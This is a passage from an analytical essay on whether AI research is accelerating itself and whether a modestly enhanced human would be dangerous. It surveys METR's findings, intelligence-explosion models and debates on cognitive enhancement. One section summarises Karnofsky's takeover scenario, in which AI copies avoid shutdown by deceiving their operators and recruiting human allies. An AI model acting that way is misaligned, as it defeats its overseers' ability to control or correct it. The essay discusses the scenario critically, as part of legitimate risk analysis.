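The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons are much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

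A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that for AI, tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. This may have exaggerated earlier progress, but it can't explain the rapid growth since March 2025, when the best models could already do tasks longer than half an hour.

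### Other reasons for a steeper trend

AI companies have spent more on chips and staff, and they have found a very productive training method called reinforcement learning. A model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It found no acceleration on another measure, which recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, though it had little early data for comparison.

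Suppose models' scores rise 10 points a year until somebody invents a new training method and the pace doubles to 20. If the method is the only cause, the pace will stay at 20 or fall back once companies have used up the easy gains. If better models are doing more of the research, the pace could rise to 25 and then 35. After one year at 20, nobody could tell from the scores alone which was happening.

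Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so it can be used to track progress separately from that stage. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a month after OpenAI released its own. Loss has fallen over time at both companies. But it misses much of what makes a model useful as a researcher, because models learn a lot about writing code and solving scientific problems during reinforcement learning.

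### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method from Anson Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method gives every model a capability number and every test a difficulty number, and a model should score about 50% on a test when the two are equal. This puts models that took different tests on the same scale.

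Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

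METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace was 10 points a year and the new one is 20, AI would account for eight of the extra ten points, and Anthropic would gain about 12 a year without it. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

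Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version of the same document it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of the research AI performs, which would help outsiders judge.

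Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at a model called Mythos, with steady progress before and after it, rather than acceleration. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

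Suppose extra computing power and better algorithms each used to contribute five points a year. If computing power still contributes five, algorithms must contribute 15 to double the total to 20, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra's own range is about 2.5 to 3 times. Researchers also need computing power to test their algorithms. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra rounds her estimate of the labour needed up to about ten times, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

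Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12, which seems to confirm her calculation, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, but people may be no better at estimating their own speed. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

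Cotra's calculation also depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. If the two matter equally, ten times the labour makes algorithms improve about three times as fast. If labour matters less, either the researchers had even more help from AI or something else caused part of the measured acceleration.

### When does faster research sustain itself?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson proposed a condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They imagine AI systems doing all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, so only more efficient software can add more AI researchers, as in Ord's account.

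Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. (In the growth equation Ord uses, *r* is λ divided by β.) If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

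| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 months | 64 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 8 months |
| 3.6 | 7 months | 7 weeks |

Eth and Davidson judged from past efficiency gains that *r* was probably above 1. In a follow-up that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used values from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. Five doublings would take 28 months if *r* were 3.6 and almost a century if it were 0.4.

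The evidence from Anthropic narrows this range only a little. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three links: better models supply more research labour, the labour produces more research, and the research produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models supplied a lot of labour. He is also slightly more optimistic about the third, because reinforcement learning turned out to be an easy source of progress.

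Davidson is less sure about the second link, and thinks that whether the acceleration would sustain itself "could go either way". He adds that fully automating AI research would make progress two or three times faster even if it did not keep accelerating.

### Are there enough chips?

The second link could fail because AI researchers need computing power to test ideas. If a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a day, ten times as many researchers would still share those 100. They can choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and try ideas on small models first. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. But some improvements work only in very large models, so small experiments would miss them.

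In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested whether labour can replace computing power, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their first model, extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In their second, which assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, extra researchers were of little use without more chips. They could not tell from the data which model was right.

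Anthropic's experience is evidence against the most pessimistic view, which is that a shortage of chips already limits the pace of AI progress. Its pace of progress roughly doubled even though its computing power did not grow any faster. As Davidson points out, this could not have happened if chips were already the limit. They could still become the limit later, once AI supplies so much labour that experiments are the scarce input.

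Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. The company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated the amount. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match a model three years later with less than 1% of the original computing power. These figures favour Eth and Davidson's view because they suggest that software can improve greatly without bigger training runs.

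But algorithms improved that quickly while companies were buying far more chips for experiments. Nobody knows how fast algorithms would have improved if the number of chips had stayed the same. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Bottlenecks are easier to see outside the AI companies. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. By Amdahl's law, this is roughly the expected increase in releases if writing code made up a little over a third of the work behind each one.

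Scientists also face a backlog of untested hypotheses. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026) surveyed 637 of them, and about 41% said their backlog had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. This should be less of a problem in AI research than in biology, because AI experiments run on computers and can start as soon as chips are free.

People also still make many of the decisions. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than the number of experiments or the amount of code.

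By November, OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for running trained models efficiently.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures contradict the time-horizon trend. He extrapolates from test scores to a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September. That is 133 times what OpenAI measured in its own work and 177 times what Google measured, so the real horizons would be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

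Naam is right that real work is messier than tests, but a 12-minute horizon makes the agents sound weaker than they are. If they succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks lasting a few hours, their success rate falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. Many of the failures probably have little to do with task length. An agent may not know something that everyone in the office knows, or somebody may have given it an impossible task. These failures still matter because a person has to find them.

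Judgment may be the models' weakest point. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such tasks, and to choosing a research direction, because nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good. If judgment improves more slowly than coding, people's decisions will limit a growing share of the research.

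### Could the engineer start the same process?

Cotra compares the effect of AI at Anthropic to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. AI companies can also run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it is good enough. The enhanced engineer has neither the extra time nor the copies.

Davidson's first link is probably weaker support for modest enhancement than it first appears. A moderate gain in ability did supply a great deal of extra research labour, but much of that labour probably came from crossing a threshold of reliability. An agent becomes far more useful to a company once it can be left alone for a day, instead of producing work that takes longer to check than to do. The engineer had already crossed that threshold before her enhancement, since her employer could leave her alone for a day.

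She might nevertheless be unusually valuable at an AI company. If agents can write the code and run the experiments, progress depends more on choosing the right experiments, which people still do better. Suppose her enhancement makes her choices 1.4 times as productive. When she had to do all the work herself, better choices improved only one person's output, but now they could improve the output of a thousand agents. That would improve the company's next model but not her own brain.

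## Would a modestly superhuman mind be dangerous?

Even if the engineer is enhanced only once, she might be dangerous in any of three ways. She might be able to overpower everyone, which is what people usually fear from a superintelligence. She might be able to cause a catastrophe alone, for instance by creating a new disease. Or she might give a government, an army or a company enough of an advantage to defeat its rivals. Causing a catastrophe takes much less ability than overpowering everyone, because she wouldn't need to control what happens afterward. Helping one side defeat another may take even less if the two were already nearly equal.

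### One genius against everyone else

The most capable people in history did not take over the world. John von Neumann, for example, helped design the atomic bomb and later sat on the commission that ran America's nuclear programme. He also favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the presidents of the time, who were presumably less intelligent, did not start one.

The enhanced engineer would need a lot of followers to rule a country, and beyond a certain point, cleverness may make it harder to lead people. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton reported in 2017 that managers' ratings as leaders rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The study covered 379 managers, few of whom can have been as clever as the engineer, so we can't infer much about her from it.

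Like Henrich, Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that individual intelligence isn't the main source of human power. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has inherited knowledge, as well as banks, the internet and other ways of working with strangers. Modern geniuses live much like Bob. Someone twice as clever as anybody else wouldn't have technology twice as good, because each person adds almost nothing to the total stock of technology. She could only buy more of what everyone else uses.

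Grace gives the example of the Manhattan Project, in which about 100,000 people took several years to build the atomic bomb. If it took three years and the engineer could do the work of 100 of them, she would need 3,000 years to build the bomb alone. If she joined the project, she would bring the bomb forward by about a day. This calculation underestimates people in key positions. Grace thinks a few individuals may have halved the work needed, though probably more by managing the project than by doing science. A very able person can also get far ahead in a field where few people work.

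Tools reduce the engineer's advantage further. Grace suggests that people who can calculate quickly in their heads may find cheaper groceries, but that they don't make much better decisions about large sums, because everyone uses a calculator for those. Planning a coup is also important enough that people would take notes rather than rely on memory.

One of Grace's arguments applies to AI but not to the engineer. An AI system may have no wages, legal rights or official position, and people can decide not to give it any. The engineer already has a bank account, a vote and a professional reputation. She could start a company or stand for office, though she would compete with millions of people who can do the same.

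Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI may be able to defeat humans even if it is strongly superior to them on only one or two dimensions (*How smart could a superintelligence get?*). Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other peoples without having significantly different brains.

Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire with about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of soldiers from neighbouring peoples, after smallpox had killed a large part of the Aztec population. Other expeditions with similar weapons failed. Only four of the roughly 300 Spaniards who marched into Florida in 1528 survived. So an advantage in weapons can be decisive if the other side is sick or divided, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it needn't come from better brains. But the conquistadors got their ships and steel from a whole society, as Grace would expect. The engineer with perfect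 recall would be strongly superior in memory, and it is hard to see how that would let her conquer anyone.

### Copies, speed and coordination

Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and working together, so she doesn't rule out that many of them could overpower humanity. A group could become overwhelmingly powerful even if no member were cleverer than the cleverest people who have lived.

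In *Modest Superintelligences* (2012), the computer engineer Wei Dai described three such groups, all based on von Neumann. The last column of the table shows the number of minds multiplied by their speed.

| Group | Number of minds | Speed of thought | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, educated from birth to pursue one goal | 100,000 | Normal | 100,000 |
| Emulated brains | 10 billion | 10 times normal | 100 billion |
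| Emulated brains with better ways of collaborating | 10²⁰ | 1,000 times normal | 10²³ |

Dai wanted to show that people could shape the future for the better even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. A country that raised the 100,000 clones might get an insurmountable lead in the most important technologies. Dai put the cost at about $100 billion, assuming $10 million per clone, but at that price the clones would cost $1 trillion.

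One reader pointed out that most of the clones would be less clever than von Neumann. If he was one in a billion, he was about six standard deviations above average. If genes explain half of the variation in intelligence, a typical clone would inherit half of that advantage and have an IQ of about 145. About one clone in 90,000 would be as clever as he was. If genes explain 70% of the variation, a typical clone would have an IQ of about 163. Dai hoped an excellent education would help too.

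The world already has about 11 million people with an IQ of 145 or more, more than a hundred for every clone. If the clones could achieve more than all these people, it would be because they shared a goal. Dai expected people with the same genes and upbringing to have similar values and so cooperate better. But identical twins who grow up together often disagree, and one reader warned Dai about young male rebels.

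Emulated brains might cooperate much better, because a copy would start with the original's memories and aims as well as its genes. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group.

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, makes a similar argument about AI that can do whatever a person can do by working remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. If training takes as much computing power as running one copy for 300 million years, the same chips can then run 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky assumed that AI would reach this level around 2036 and estimated that its developer could run several hundred million copies, which is over a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces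 and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more chips.

People could try to switch the AIs off. Karnofsky thinks the AIs could prevent this by recruiting human allies to rent servers for them, or by deceiving the companies that run them.

Karnofsky leaves aside why AIs would want to defeat humanity and assumes that they cooperate. A reply, *some thoughts on ai could defeat all of us combined*, objects that the argument depends on the AIs coordinating fluidly across their whole population. No group of several hundred million people has ever managed that. Copies of one AI model may coordinate more easily because they are so alike, but they would have to agree on a plan while people were monitoring them. If they could, it is hard to avoid Karnofsky's conclusion that they could defeat humanity.

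Dai's and Karnofsky's arguments give us reason to worry about enormous numbers of ordinary minds, but little reason to worry about the engineer, who has no copies and thinks at normal speed.

### Is it easier to do harm than to prevent it?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement would make a catastrophe more likely unless people also became morally better. Enhancement would speed up science, which would make terrible weapons easier to produce, and a few people would want to use them. Their *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013) defends this argument and calls for research into biological ways of making people more moral.

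Persson and Savulescu's central claim is that it is easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good. Most people with a car could kill several others today by driving into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many lives. The two philosophers compare a person's life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes one card. They call the worst case "Ultimate Harm", which means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody could do an equal amount of good, because someone who prevents Ultimate Harm once can't ensure that nobody will cause it later.

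A very small proportion of malicious people would be enough to create a substantial risk of catastrophe. Suppose 10,000 people could cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does it within 50 years is 39%. If enhancement doubles the number of people who could cause one, the chance rises to 63%. But if it also helps other people foil half the attempts, the chance falls back to 39%. Whether enhancement makes a catastrophe more likely therefore depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

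Most attackers have not lacked raw intelligence. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, reportedly scored 167 on an IQ test as a child, about what the engineer would score on the most generous assumptions. He killed three people in 17 years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill. Its nerve gas attack two years later killed more than a dozen people. Doubling these attackers' working memory would not have given them the practical experience or materials they needed.

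These cases don't refute Persson and Savulescu, who worry that weapons will require less skill as science advances. They expect that perhaps millions of people will be able to destroy life on Earth this century. If they are right, the main danger from enhancement is that thousands of well-meaning scientists will make discoveries that others misuse. The enhanced engineer might unknowingly contribute to a catastrophe in this way.

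The philosopher John Harris called the claim that harming is easier than helping "manifestly absurd" in a 2011 article. He cited the airline passenger Jasper Schuringa, who stopped a terrorist from blowing up a plane, and vaccines that protect people permanently. He also pointed out that incompetence and stupidity can cause disasters, and believed better thinking would help people deal with almost any threat. Persson and Savulescu replied that few people are ever in Schuringa's position. They added that the campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas someone who wanted to spread the disease would need less time and less medical knowledge.

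The argument that ordinary people often have the opportunity to do great harm is convincing. But preventing harm doesn't have to be as easy as causing it, because far more people work on prevention, and they could be enhanced too.

Elizabeth Fenton raises a different problem in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010). Nobody yet knows how to make people more moral by biological means, and finding out would take a lot of science, which cognitive enhancement could speed up. Slowing science down to delay the danger would therefore delay moral enhancement too. Gordon and Ragonese make much the same objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022). Adam Carter and Emma Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), question whether the two kinds of enhancement are separate, since thinking well may require certain moral goods.

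Fenton also thinks Persson and Savulescu underestimate the benefits of science. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a small amount. Fenton replies that the gains look small only to people who already live well. Someone with a serious disease or failing crops could gain a great deal. And refusing to enhance people might lead to human extinction if only cleverer scientists could stop climate change or some other threat.

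Persson and Savulescu say they never proposed halting cognitive enhancement. They want people to use some of the extra science it produces to look for moral enhancements. But they suspect that technological progress has been bad on balance since people acquired the means to cause Ultimate Harm, and that it will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly.

### A tiny improvement for ten million scientists

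In *Three Ways to Advance Science*, Bostrom (2008) imagines a cheap, safe drug that improves people's thinking by 1%. Nobody who took it would notice much difference. But if all the world's 10 million scientists took it, science would speed up about as much as if 100,000 more scientists had joined them. Bostrom says that even Einstein or Darwin at their best could not contribute that much in a year.

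This assumes that a scientist who thinks 1% better will produce about 1% more, and that additional scientists will achieve as much as existing ones, which is a little optimistic. Bostrom meant the example as a reason to fund enhancement research. Persson and Savulescu would add that some of the extra discoveries would help people build weapons.

The same arithmetic applies to rival groups. Suppose two countries each have 10,000 people developing a new weapon, which will take them ten years. If one country gives all its researchers an implant that makes them 1.4 times as productive, it will finish in about seven years, almost three years before its rival. If only the engineer gets the implant, her country will finish about three and a half hours early. If both countries enhance everyone, neither gets a lead, but the world has almost three years less to prepare for the weapon.

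A lead of a few years may not be enough for conquest. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did, and it did not take over the world. A more ruthless government, or one with a weapon that protected it from retaliation, might have acted differently. The risk of conquest from enhancement is greatest when one group can keep the enhancement to itself.

### Could cleverer people make AI safe?

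Yudkowsky warned in 2009 that upgrades could damage a mind, but he now regards enhancing humans as one of the best hopes of surviving AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes this hope in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction. The idea is to delay the most advanced AI and meanwhile produce people clever enough to solve AI alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what its developers intend.

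The book's online supplement is more cautious. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether such a plan would work, and recommend investing in other approaches as well. They prefer enhanced people to AI partly because enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, while an AI that has learned to talk like a person may be very different internally.

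Benson-Tilsen also argues more generally that making people cleverer would probably reduce existential risk, because making them less clever would not reduce it and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest. This argument applies the reversal test, which Bostrom helped devise to expose bias towards the status quo.

It is not obvious that greater intelligence makes humanity safer. People who were too dull to understand physics could never have built nuclear weapons, so a less clever humanity might have been safer in 1900. If everyone became duller today, they would still have the weapons and would probably handle them worse. The case for greater intelligence is therefore stronger now than it was then, but a small increase could still make us less safe even if a large one would make us safer, because slightly cleverer researchers might build dangerous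 AI sooner without being able to make it safe.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen sets the goal of producing many people who are seven SDs above average. That corresponds to an IQ of 205 and would occur naturally in about one person in a trillion. The engineer would be only about 4.4 SDs above average, even on the most generous assumptions. Benson-Tilsen thinks that editing genes in an adult's brain could add two or three SDs at best, so the plan relies mostly on children with carefully chosen genes.

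A child born in 2030 would be 25 in 2055. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* sets out the common objection that AI capable of taking over the world will probably arrive within a decade or two, when such children would have barely begun to contribute. Benson-Tilsen answers that we probably have time, and that delaying AI helps only if people use the delay to find a way out. Given how fast AI has improved since 2025, the reprogenetics plan seems to depend on a very long delay. A modest enhancement that worked in adults would be much quicker, but it would produce more people like those already working on the problem.

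### Would enhanced people keep their values?

A cleverer person with bad goals could do more harm, so it matters whether enhancement changes what people want. The engineer keeps her old motives by definition, but a real implant might change them. In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) discusses people who received deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some acquired new dispositions and no longer felt like themselves. They had agreed to have their symptoms treated and didn't expect their personality to change. Brennan suggests that people who choose an enhancement will be better prepared for such changes, but their values could still change even if they were prepared.

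Benson-Tilsen thinks the risk is greater for emulated brains. Structures below the cortex have a lot to do with what people value. Their cells and connections are also more varied than those of the cortex, so modeling them accurately would take much more work. Engineers would copy what they could and fill in the rest by trial and error until the emulation worked. If they judged it mainly by how well it solved problems, they might produce an emulation that excelled at mathematics but no longer cared about other people.

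A person's values can also change without brain damage. Some people who have discussed such plans fear that a greatly enhanced person's insights would lead them to revise their moral views unpredictably. The new views might be better, since people who think more carefully sometimes become less cruel, but nobody else could easily check whether they were.

One proposed safeguard is to enhance only people who have proved trustworthy, but this gives a few people an advantage over everyone else. Another is to let everyone have the enhancement, which increases the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. For a modest enhancement, universal access seems safer, because the advantage is too small to turn most malicious people into effective mass murderers, whereas a government with exclusive access could enhance thousands of researchers.

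Most human goals also give people little reason to seize power. Grace points out that someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead. If the engineer mostly wants to finish her bridge and spend more time with her children, four extra chunks of working memory will help her do that.

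### Agar's case against radical enhancement

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), as Brennan describes it, the philosopher Nicholas Agar supports some enhancement and objects only to radical enhancement. A moderate enhancement improves an important ability to a level within or just beyond what people can already achieve, while a radical enhancement takes it far beyond that.

Someone who has been enhanced may find their former life so boring and irrelevant that they stop caring about it, which Agar regards as a threat to their identity. Science and sport may also lose much of their meaning for unenhanced people. Unenhanced scientists might know that enhanced people had explained the origin of the universe but be unable to understand the explanation.

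Agar's most relevant objection is about moral status. Radically enhanced beings might think they mattered more than ordinary people, and might even be right. They could then treat ordinary people as humans now treat other animals, for example by experimenting on them or rescuing them last after a disaster. Agar doesn't say this is certain, but thinks the way humans treat animals is a reason not to take the risk.

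Whether the engineer's enhancement is moderate by Agar's definition depends on which one she gets. Doubling her working memory would probably leave her reasoning within the present human range. Better calibration would let her match the best forecasters. Perfect recall would count as radical because it would take her memory far beyond anyone else's, but she might still be much less powerful than a moderately enhanced general. Agar's distinction is therefore a poor guide to who could do the most harm, though he didn't design it for that purpose.

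Brennan thinks people could reach radical enhancement safely through many moderate steps. Each generation would improve a little and get used to its new abilities before the next improvement. To avoid a sudden jump, some enhancements would have to happen before birth or in early childhood, and later ones would have to be moderate compared with the person's abilities from about the age of two.

Enhancing people in small steps would largely answer Agar's worry about identity, since nobody would lose touch with their earlier self. It would do less to protect families who declined enhancement. If each generation gained ten IQ points, then after ten generations those families' descendants would live among people who scored about 100 points higher. They would face the danger Agar describes, even though no single step was radical.
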